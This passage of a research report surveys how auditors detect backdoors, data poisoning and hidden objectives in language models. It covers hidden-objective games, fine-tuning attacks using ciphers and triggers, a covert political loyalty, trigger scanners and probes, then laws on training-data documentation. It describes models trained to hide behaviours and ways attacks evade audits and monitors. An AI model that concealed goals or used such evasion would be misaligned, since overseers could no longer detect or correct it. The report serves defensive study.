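Xiao and Aranguri traced a fault in the OLMo 2 model to its training data without specifying the bad behaviour in advance. They measured how preference training had changed the model's answers to a random sample of real users' prompts, then grouped prompts and training pairs that showed similar changes. One group contained harmful requests that the model had started to answer, along with the mislabelled pairs that had taught it to do so. A person still had to inspect the groups and recognise the problem. The method could find this fault because formatting instructions set it off, and ordinary users add them often enough that the sample already contained some.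 A random sample of users' prompts would be very unlikely to contain a secret trigger.

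## What auditors find with and without the training data

Auditors who check a model before its release usually have no bad output to trace, so they first have to find out whether anything is wrong. Their chances may depend on what the developer lets them examine. To measure this, researchers train a bad behaviour into a model and challenge auditors to find it. The most useful experiments give auditors different kinds of access to the same model, but there are only a few.

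### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test, a game that Anthropic organised. One group of researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and avoid revealing it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. These biases lead reward models to overrate certain answers.

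Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three identified the objective using behavioural tests, searches of the training data and interpretability tools, which help people understand a model's internal calculations. The fourth team did not have the training data and failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broad review of safety research, concludes that success depended heavily on seeing samples of the data.

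However, the game doesn't cleanly separate the value of the data from the value of the weights, because the losing team had neither. It could only send prompts to the model and read its answers. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, cite the game as evidence that sparse autoencoders can recover a hidden objective, while asking the model directly never worked. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, and using one requires the weights. With only four teams, skill or luck could also have affected the result.

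The hidden objective had no secret trigger, so it could influence the model's answers to ordinary prompts. A team without the training data would have even less evidence of a backdoor, which changes the model's answers only when its trigger is present.

### Eight attacks on a fine-tuning service

Some AI companies let customers upload a dataset and fine-tune a model on the company's servers. A malicious customer could use this to remove the model's safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an automated auditor could detect such attacks before anyone used the fine-tuned model. The auditor was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which could choose among several tools and had to finish with a risk score from 0 to 10.

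The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models on eight malicious datasets and five harmless ones. Most of the malicious examples looked innocent when read one at a time. One dataset taught the model to discuss harmful subjects in a cipher, another made it write insecure code after a trigger, and a third contained only lists of numbers written by a misbehaving model, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. The auditor examined each of the 13 fine-tuned models 20 times with each set of tools.

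The table shows how often it detected an attack at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen audit of a malicious model scored higher than a randomly chosen audit of a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected | Probability of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
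| A standard test made up of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| The data and queries | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The data, queries and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All of the previous row, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The auditor did far better with only the data than with only queries. Adding queries to the data didn't help by itself, but results improved greatly when the auditor could use what it had read to design a test. For example, after reading three training examples written in a cipher, it worked out the code and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question. The original model's reply was confused, but the fine-tuned model answered the question. An auditor without the data would have had to guess the cipher. Egler and colleagues report that the auditor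 could also find a backdoor's trigger in the data.

The exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern. Each set of tools was used in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate is a single false alarm. If the researchers had allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with every tool in the last row would have dropped from 56.2% to 6.2%, while the rate with the adapted test but without summaries or code would have dropped only from 47.7% to 45.3%. But the training data gave higher detection rates than queries at every false-alarm rate the researchers reported.

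Some of the false alarms may also have been reasonable, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. A more serious limitation is that fine-tuning datasets are small, so the results may not apply to pretraining audits. Even at this scale, the auditor had trouble detecting one attack from the data alone, because its harmful examples were hidden in data that was 99% harmless.

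### One covert loyalty, two kinds of audit

Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already seemed inclined towards such acts. In test conversations about that politician with a user who seemed so inclined, the models encouraged such acts about 70% of the time. When the conversation was about a different politician, they did so at most once in 100 conversations.

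The first kind of audit could only send prompts and read the replies. To see how much background knowledge mattered, the researchers wrote prompts for five levels of auditor:

1. The auditor knows that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that the objective may be a secret loyalty.
3. The auditor knows what activates the loyalty, but not whom it benefits.
4. The auditor knows whom it benefits, but not what activates it.
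5. The auditor knows both.

At each level, they tried five static methods, which use a fixed list of prompts. Some prompts asked the model about its loyalty, and others gave it the opening words of a confession to continue. Each model produced 150 responses per level. At the three lowest levels, no response from any model revealed the loyalty. At the fourth level, 3% to 6% of the responses from each of the three main models did.

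The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations and adapts its questions. It couldn't reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals at the three lowest levels either. At the highest level, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so a real auditor would find even this result hard to interpret.

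A better black-box audit might succeed where these failed. The published examples of the static prompts are all questions or hints about a loyalty, and none recreates the situation that activates it. Finding nothing in 150 responses is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, which a larger audit might detect.

For the second kind of audit, another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random transcripts from each of several training mixes and rated how concerning each transcript was on a scale from 1 to 5. Its instructions didn't mention politics or loyalty, so it had no more help than the auditors at the lowest level. In three of the mixes, the researchers diluted the poison with ordinary conversations.

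| Poisoned share of the mix | Transcripts rated 5 | Poisoned transcripts among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The static methods again found nothing at the three lowest levels in models trained on these mixes. Reading the data therefore revealed something that the black-box audits of the same models missed.

The numbers are very small, though, and the data audit missed many poisoned transcripts too. A sample of 100 transcripts from the first mix would contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones on average, so the auditor probably gave the top rating to fewer than half of them. It also gave the top rating to two harmless transcripts in each of the three samples. A sample of similar conversations from a clean dataset would probably get about two top ratings, compared with three for the sample with the lowest share of poison.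 Somebody would have to read the flagged transcripts to tell these datasets apart. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged sample is enough to start an investigation, but they don't report a test on clean data.

Even the lowest share is far above what an attacker needs in pretraining. The poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model was about 20,000 times smaller, so a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain no poisoned ones.

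The poison in this experiment was also easy to recognise because it openly encouraged extreme acts. Draganov and colleagues used less obvious poison, which survived even when another model paraphrased every sample. They recommend adding audits of the finished model and methods that examine its internals.

### What access to the weights adds

Neither the fine-tuning study nor the loyalty study tested an auditor who had the weights but no data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or loyalty to a particular country, and trained them not to admit to it. An automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with 13 sets of tools, none of which gave it the training data. It could make ten guesses about the behaviour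 and succeeded if any was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% without using the weights, by having a second language model write many different pieces of text for the audited model to continue. The tools that used the model's internals were less effective, and one designed to push its internal activity towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

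The result also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were the easiest to audit, and the best tool found it in more than 80% of runs. Tools that used the weights also helped on most of these models. These tools made little difference for models trained on example conversations, and they often made the results worse when the researchers had trained a model more thoroughly not to confess.

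Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the auditor. The auditor sometimes hardly used the tool, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or didn't understand what the evidence meant. A human expert or a stronger model might do better with the same tools. Still, access to the weights alone gave this auditor so little advantage that it is more plausible that the training data was important in Anthropic's game.

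Every model the auditor investigated had a hidden behaviour, and the auditor was instructed to identify it. The success rates therefore don't measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

The strongest evidence for weights-only detection comes from a scanner for backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues developed at Microsoft (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). They noticed that backdoored models often memorise poisoned training examples better than clean ones, and that a trigger changes a model's internal activity in recognisable ways.

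The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the results.
3. It tests pieces of these strings as possible triggers and keeps the ten with the most suspicious effect on the model.
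4. It adds each of these candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's answers change drastically.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a possible trigger x, the scanner calculates

L(x) = average over test prompts p of [γA(x, p) + δE(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A measures how much attention the model pays to x when it processes the rest of the prompt. A tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. E measures how unpredictable the model's output is, and it falls when a trigger forces the model into a fixed response. D measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts, and a low total is suspicious.

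The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. Most had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger, and six had learned to write insecure code.

| Model family | Backdoor | Models tested | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
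| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

In total, the scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-sentence backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

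The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as requiring no knowledge of the bad behaviour. The search requires none, but the last step used one test for backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce insecure code. An auditor might need a new test to find a backdoor that did something else.

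The scanner may also be less effective against the attacks that Souly and colleagues studied. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only on backdoors planted through fine-tuning, and they trained until the models had learned the backdoors well. A model pretrained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of clean tokens, then trained further on clean data, may not retain the documents well enough to reproduce them.

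*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a model will reveal its poison when left to write freely. Of 512 texts sampled from a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with Harry Potter, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The paper did not test Microsoft's complete scanner, and it was also presenting a method of its own. Even so, the result suggests that a trigger based on a subject or attitude is harder to recover than an exact phrase.

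Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a larger defence. It requires the model's files, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless.

The scanner works by extracting some of the model's training data from the model. An auditor with the full training record already has that data but may not know where to look. The two methods could work well together if the auditor searched the record for phrases the scanner produced. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this combination.

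### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a much larger search for ways to detect backdoors in finished models. Its TrojAI programme began in 2020 and covered image classifiers, language models and other systems. Independent testers tried competing teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

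The first approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. The second approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes more computing power but was probably more successful, especially on larger models.

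Neither approach solved the problem for large language models, and Reese and colleagues call this a "security crisis". There are too many possible text inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They base their verdict on practical experience rather than on the undetectability theorem. Microsoft's scanner partly avoids the problem by searching only strings the model itself produces, but this works only if the trigger is among them.

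TrojAI also found that clean models can have natural backdoors. For example, if most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger. Detecting one reveals a real weakness, but is not evidence of sabotage. An auditor with the training data could at least look for the examples that produced the shortcut.

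IARPA focused on finished models because organisations often use models from suppliers who don't share their data. Searching training data for poison was outside TrojAI's scope, so the programme doesn't show whether its teams would have done better with the data. TrojAI's final report still recommends sourcing data carefully and checking where a model came from.

### Detecting a backdoor as it activates

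Some of the most impressive results from methods that use a model's internals are on the easier problem of telling when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of backdoored models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes had a more than 99% chance of scoring a case where the model was about to misbehave above one where it wasn't. They worked even when the examples used to build them were unrelated to the trigger.

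A probe can detect the misbehaviour only if someone sends the trigger. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in service, where an attacker will eventually have to use the trigger, than for checking a model before release. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to fool a known probe, and that the signal the probe detects may differ in other models.

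*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly strong results on language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to find unknown triggers from a model's internals. It succeeded with simple backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

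Auditors can also monitor a model without its weights. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, asked language models that were sorting texts into categories to explain each decision. If a trigger had determined the category, the explanation often had little to do with the text. Checking for this mismatch detected four common attacks better than the other methods they tried, but it was much less reliable against an attacker who had also trained the model to give convincing explanations.

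### Comparing the results

The table groups the main results by what the auditor could use.

| Access | Study | Behaviour tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Marks and colleagues | One hidden objective | The only team failed |
| Queries only | Egler and colleagues | Eight fine-tuning attacks | Detected 1.4% at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Queries only | Lamerton and Roger | Covert political loyalty | Static methods found nothing at the three lowest levels of knowledge |
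| Queries only | Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviours | Succeeded in 35.5% of runs, or 58.0% with the best tool |
| Weights and queries | Sheshadri and colleagues | The same 14 behaviours | Less successful than the best method without weights |
| Weights and queries | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Backdoors with fixed triggers | Found 41 of 47, with no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Weights and queries | Reese and colleagues | Backdoors in many kinds of model | Trigger search did best, but large language models remained unsolved |
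| Data only | Egler and colleagues | The same eight attacks | Detected 23.1% at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Data only | Lamerton and Roger | The same covert loyalty | 33% to 71% of top-rated transcripts were poisoned |
| Data and queries, with all tools | Egler and colleagues | The same eight attacks | Detected 56.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Data, weights and queries | Marks and colleagues | The same hidden objective | All three teams succeeded |

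Only four of these studies vary the auditor's access while keeping the trained behaviour the same. Two of them, by Egler and colleagues and by Lamerton and Roger, compare using the training data with querying the model, and the data was more useful in both. Sheshadri and colleagues compare querying the model with and without access to its weights. In Anthropic's game, the winning teams had both the data and the weights, and the losing team had neither.

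None of the four studies compares an auditor who has only the data with one who has only the weights. Comparing the scanner's 41 out of 47 with the 23.1% in the fine-tuning study would be misleading, because the scanner looked for fixed triggers, while the other auditor faced a wider range of attacks, several designed to look harmless in the data.

None of the studies isolates the effect of a reproducible training process either. The auditors who received data could trust that it was the real training data because the researchers had trained the models themselves. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can also trust its data, because it does the training on its own servers. An outside auditor would need a replay of the training run to have the same assurance, and these experiments didn't include one.

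Researchers could measure what replay adds by giving two groups of auditors the same backdoored models and the same declared data, and letting only one group repeat the training. The declared data would include the poison in some cases and omit it in others. The group with replay should have a clear advantage when the poison is omitted. When it is included, any advantage would have to come from using replay to test suspicious documents.

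## What laws and standards ask developers to document

The auditors in these experiments received training data from the researchers who had prepared it, but an outside auditor of a commercial model gets only what the developer chooses to share or the law requires. As of December 2026, the main laws and standards mostly call for descriptions of the data. None of those covered here requires a record complete enough for someone else to repeat the training run.

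### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed documentation duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they have applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models. The Commission's *Article 53*, the official text with the July 2026 amendments, requires a provider to keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model. The provider must give this documentation on request to a national authority or to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models.

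An annex to the Act requires the documentation to cover at least the main design choices, the computing power used, and the type, origin and curation of the data, including how the provider looked for unsuitable sources. A written description is enough, and the provider doesn't have to keep the data in the order used in training. The annex doesn't mention random seeds or checkpoints.

Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter document. It must include information on the type and provenance of the data and the methods of curation, according to the annex reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Providers may protect their trade secrets, so a customer who suspects poisoning can't use this provision to demand the data.

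Providers must publish a summary of their training content using a compulsory template. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes the contents as high-level information. Providers name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they collected the most text, generally the top 10%. The lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, judge that this gives an aggregate picture without precise detail. That may be enough for a newspaper checking whether a developer copied its site, but someone looking for poisoned data needs to know which pages the developer downloaded and what they contained that day. The summary might not show 250 poisoned documents on obscure sites.

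Providers of open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation but still have to publish the public summary. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free licence. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. The exemption makes little sense for detecting poisoning, because published weights are a poor substitute for information about the data.

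The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under the Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. Such an evaluation could become the closest thing in EU law to an audit of a training pipeline, but the experts could replay a run only if the provider happened to have kept the necessary record.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The security measures are mostly meant to prevent theft of unreleased weights. The measures against insiders include background checks and looking for signs of tampering in the training data, but the chapter doesn't specify how to look for tampering, how much poisoned data a check should be able to find, or what record to keep.

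### The poisoning clause for high-risk systems

The AI Act mentions poisoning by name in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. It lists tampering with pre-trained components as a separate attack, called model poisoning, so a company can't ignore a backdoor just because it came with someone else's model.

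The clause was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products in August 2028. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in technical standards as one reason for the changes. Those standards matter because Article 15 sets no detection rate and names no method.

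The high-risk rules also let authorities obtain the datasets used to develop a system, and demand its source code when documents and tests don't settle whether it complies. These rights may not reach far up the supply chain, though. A bank that fine-tunes another company's language model to assess loans can hand over its fine-tuning data, but it probably never had the pretraining data.

### California and Illinois

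California's training-data disclosure law (AB 2013) has applied since January 2026 to generative AI that developers offer to the public in the state. A developer must post a summary of its datasets on its website, covering their sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, how it cleaned them, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted material. The collection dates might help an investigator rule out a malicious web page that appeared after the data was collected. The law does not require a copy or fingerprints of the data, or an audit.

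Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires independent annual audits, unlike similar laws in California and New York. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three states' laws otherwise very similar.

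The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows the Act's rules on frameworks and reports. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful supervision, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant write slightly insecure code might not count as a catastrophic risk, even if it affects millions of users.

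The requirement most relevant to backdoors is that the framework describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. The framework needn't describe how the developer checks its training data. However, the Act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about doing so. It doesn't require developers to promise to keep replayable records, but if one did so in its framework, the auditor would have to check that it kept them.

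### Voluntary guidance and standards

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, guidance for organisations that train or use AI. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking hashes when data is stored or moved, and signing each authorised revision. It also discusses the attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, which involves buying expired web domains.

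The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers poisoning in two main documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks, including backdoors, and reviews the defences and their limits. A more practical 2024 supplement to NIST's guide to secure software development recommends tracking the provenance of models and their components, and analysing data for signs of poisoning before training. Neither document is binding. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write more concrete guidance on protecting AI systems from tampering, with government experts helping to test the defences. They point out that a framework already defines levels of security against theft of model weights, but none does so for tampering.

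SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) comes from the software industry. It has three main build levels:

- At level 1, the producer supplies a provenance document that describes how it built the software.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the document.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing keys out of reach of the people who define the build steps.

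A company could treat a training run as a build and the resulting weights as the product. The provenance document would then include a fingerprint of the weights and could list the data, code and settings. But SLSA doesn't guarantee that the list of inputs is complete, and even level 3 doesn't require a second party to get the same result. An early draft had a fourth level that called for reproducible builds unless the producer could justify an exception, but the designers dropped it from version 1.0.

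The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires more disclosure of code than any of the laws. A developer must publish the model's weights and the complete code for training and running it, including the settings. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data, but must describe it in detail and list the public and purchasable datasets and where to obtain them. The definition doesn't specifically require random seeds, and a link to a public dataset doesn't identify which version the developer used.

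### What each text covers

The table shows what each text requires or, for voluntary texts, recommends.

| Text | Identifies the data | Gives access to it | Fixes it with hashes | Records code and seeds | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation, general-purpose models | By type, origin and curation | No, only to a description | No | Describes the method, not full code or seeds | The Commission may evaluate the model or appoint experts |
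| EU public training-data summary | Large datasets and main web domains | No | No | No | None built in, but the AI Office can enforce the duty |
| EU code of practice, security chapter | No | No | No | No | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions, but no replay |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Describes datasets and their origin | To authorities, where relevant | No | Authorities may obtain code; seeds not specified | By authorities and, for some systems, an outside assessor |
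| California's AB 2013 | Summary of sources or owners | No | No | No | No |
| Illinois's audit duty, from 2028 | No | To the auditor, if reasonably necessary | No | No | Annual audit of compliance with the framework rules |
| *AI Data Security* | Recommends tracking origin | No | Recommended | No | No replay or regular outside audit |
| NIST's guidance | Recommends tracking origin | No | Recommends integrity checks | Recommends tracking code; seeds not specified | No |
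| SLSA, build level 3 | If the build service lists it as an input | No | For the output, and for listed inputs | Build settings; seeds only if the developer includes them | Users can check the signature, but nobody has to rebuild |
| Open Source Initiative's definition | Detailed description and list of obtainable datasets | Only where others already offer it | No | Code and settings; seeds not specified | No |

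A developer could meet the requirements in every row and still be unable to show that its model's weights came from the data it described. None of the texts specifically requires developers to document random seeds, which are needed to replay a training run, and only three, all voluntary, call for hashes or other integrity checks.

### The case for requiring a replayable record

Hatta argues for a stronger requirement by analogy with the GPL, a software licence that obliges anyone who distributes a program to provide its source code. This must include everything needed to generate the working program, including the scripts that control the build, so users don't have to trust the distributor about what the program contains. Hatta wants developers of advanced AI to list every input in machine-readable form and either train deterministically or state in advance how large a numerical difference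 is acceptable.

Few users would repeat a training run themselves, so Hatta proposes public services, run by a neutral consortium, that retrain models or parts of them and publish fingerprints of the results. Debian already has testers who do the equivalent for ordinary software. Hatta would apply the main requirements to government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine, and he suggests that reproducibility could be used to test whether a model is open enough for the EU's exemption.

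Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned about hostile states and insiders. They warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out deliberate tampering. They want developers to log every change to the data, record who approved each release, and require more than one person to authorise important steps. With these records, investigators could work out after an incident which change introduced the poison. Employees who know this may be less willing to poison the data, although the records would be a weaker deterrent to someone who can pass poison off as a contractor's honest work.

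Banerjee and Aarne call for voluntary standards and for research into replicable training, but they do not ask for a legal duty to make training runs replayable.

### Cost, secrecy and legal limits

Hatta concedes that, at 2026 prices, full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model is not a meaningful obligation for most developers. He would start with small models for particular fields and let outsiders check samples of larger runs. Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, would confine security requirements to frontier systems and spare smaller developers the expense. Training runs for small models are cheaper to replay, but a backdoor in a frontier model could affect far more people.

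The computing overhead depends largely on whether the results have to match on other people's chips. Separately, Banerjee and Aarne expect serious storage bottlenecks if developers keep the weights, optimizer state and other details from every step. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights and the optimizer's two running averages, at 32 bits each, take up about 4.9 terabytes. Saving them at each of 100,000 steps would require 486 petabytes, while saving them at every thousandth step would require 486 terabytes, and the developer could keep only fingerprints for the steps between. A rule that requires checkpoints and fingerprints is therefore much more practical than one that requires a copy of everything.

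Even a practical rule could help large companies by burdening their smaller competitors. Hatta acknowledges this risk, citing work by Widder, West and Whittaker on how "open" AI tends to favour established firms. He proposes scaling the duties to the size and use of the model and sharing the cost of checking through a consortium.

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI took the trade-secrets objection to court. It sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the state was forcing it to reveal valuable information about its datasets. The law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and a company that objects to that is unlikely to accept publishing the data itself. Lawmakers have accepted part of this concern. The EU has confidentiality rules for documents that providers submit, and Illinois allows developers to redact what they publish.

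Copyright and privacy are harder to solve by compromise, because a developer may be willing to publish its data but have no right to. Hatta explains that the Open Source Initiative settled for descriptions of training data because the data can contain personal information and copyrighted works. Developers may also have collected it under legal exceptions for text and data mining, which can permit copying for analysis but not redistribution. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, replies that a description fails the traditional test for source code, because it is not the form in which a programmer would want to modify the system. Some Debian developers argue that most models meeting the Initiative's definition would fail Debian's own rules for the same reason.

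Long-term storage also conflicts with privacy. If a developer has to erase personal information from the archive, an auditor can no longer replay the original steps that used it. The auditor can use a fingerprint to detect that a document is missing, but not to restore it.

Publication could also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues' attack on image collections, for example, relied on published lists of web addresses. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional operation in which Chinese intelligence steals engineers' credentials, works out how a company filters its data, and floods public code repositories with poisoned data that will pass the filters. If the company had published its filters, the attackers would not need to steal credentials to learn how they work.

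This objection is stronger for filters than for sources. Even without seeing a list, an attacker can safely assume that most developers use Wikipedia and public code. Publishing the filter only after training would protect that run, but not the next one if the developer reuses the filter.

### Showing the record only to an auditor

Most of these objections are to publication, so developers could instead show the full record only to an accredited auditor. The auditor could read the filters, search the data and choose training steps to replay. Copyright and privacy law would still apply, but confidential inspection is easier to justify than publishing the data.

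An Act of the Illinois General Assembly offers a partial model for audits. It gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but developers may require them to read documents on company premises and may restrict notes and copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Auditors must have shown competence and have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. But the Act sets up no public body to accredit auditors, and each developer chooses and pays its own. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year therefore has a reason to be lenient, even without a financial stake in the company.

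Rules that keep the record on the developer's premises can also weaken a replay. If auditors can't take the data away, they have to repeat the training on machines the developer supplies. An insider who controls those machines could make a false record appear to match. Auditors could reduce this risk by bringing their own software and hardware, but the Act doesn't say whether a developer must allow it.

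The auditor is also a security risk. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams so that no single insider understands the whole pipeline. An auditor who reviews all of it becomes such an insider, and one who works for several developers would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Several auditors could each review a different part, but they would miss an attack that can be recognized only by seeing the parts together.

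Outsiders have to trust an audit verdict they can't check. The Illinois developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but both the public copy and the copy it sends to the state are redacted. A public fingerprint of the full record would let a court or a second auditor later confirm that the developer had shown everyone the same record. Confidential proofs might eventually let the public check more, but they aren't ready for frontier training.

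Confidential audits also give up the chance that someone outside the audit will notice a problem. Andres Freund wasn't auditing xz when he found its backdoor, and Xiao and Aranguri could trace a fault in OLMo 2 to mislabelled training pairs because Ai2 had published the pairs. An auditor with a fixed contract and a list of questions might have missed both problems.
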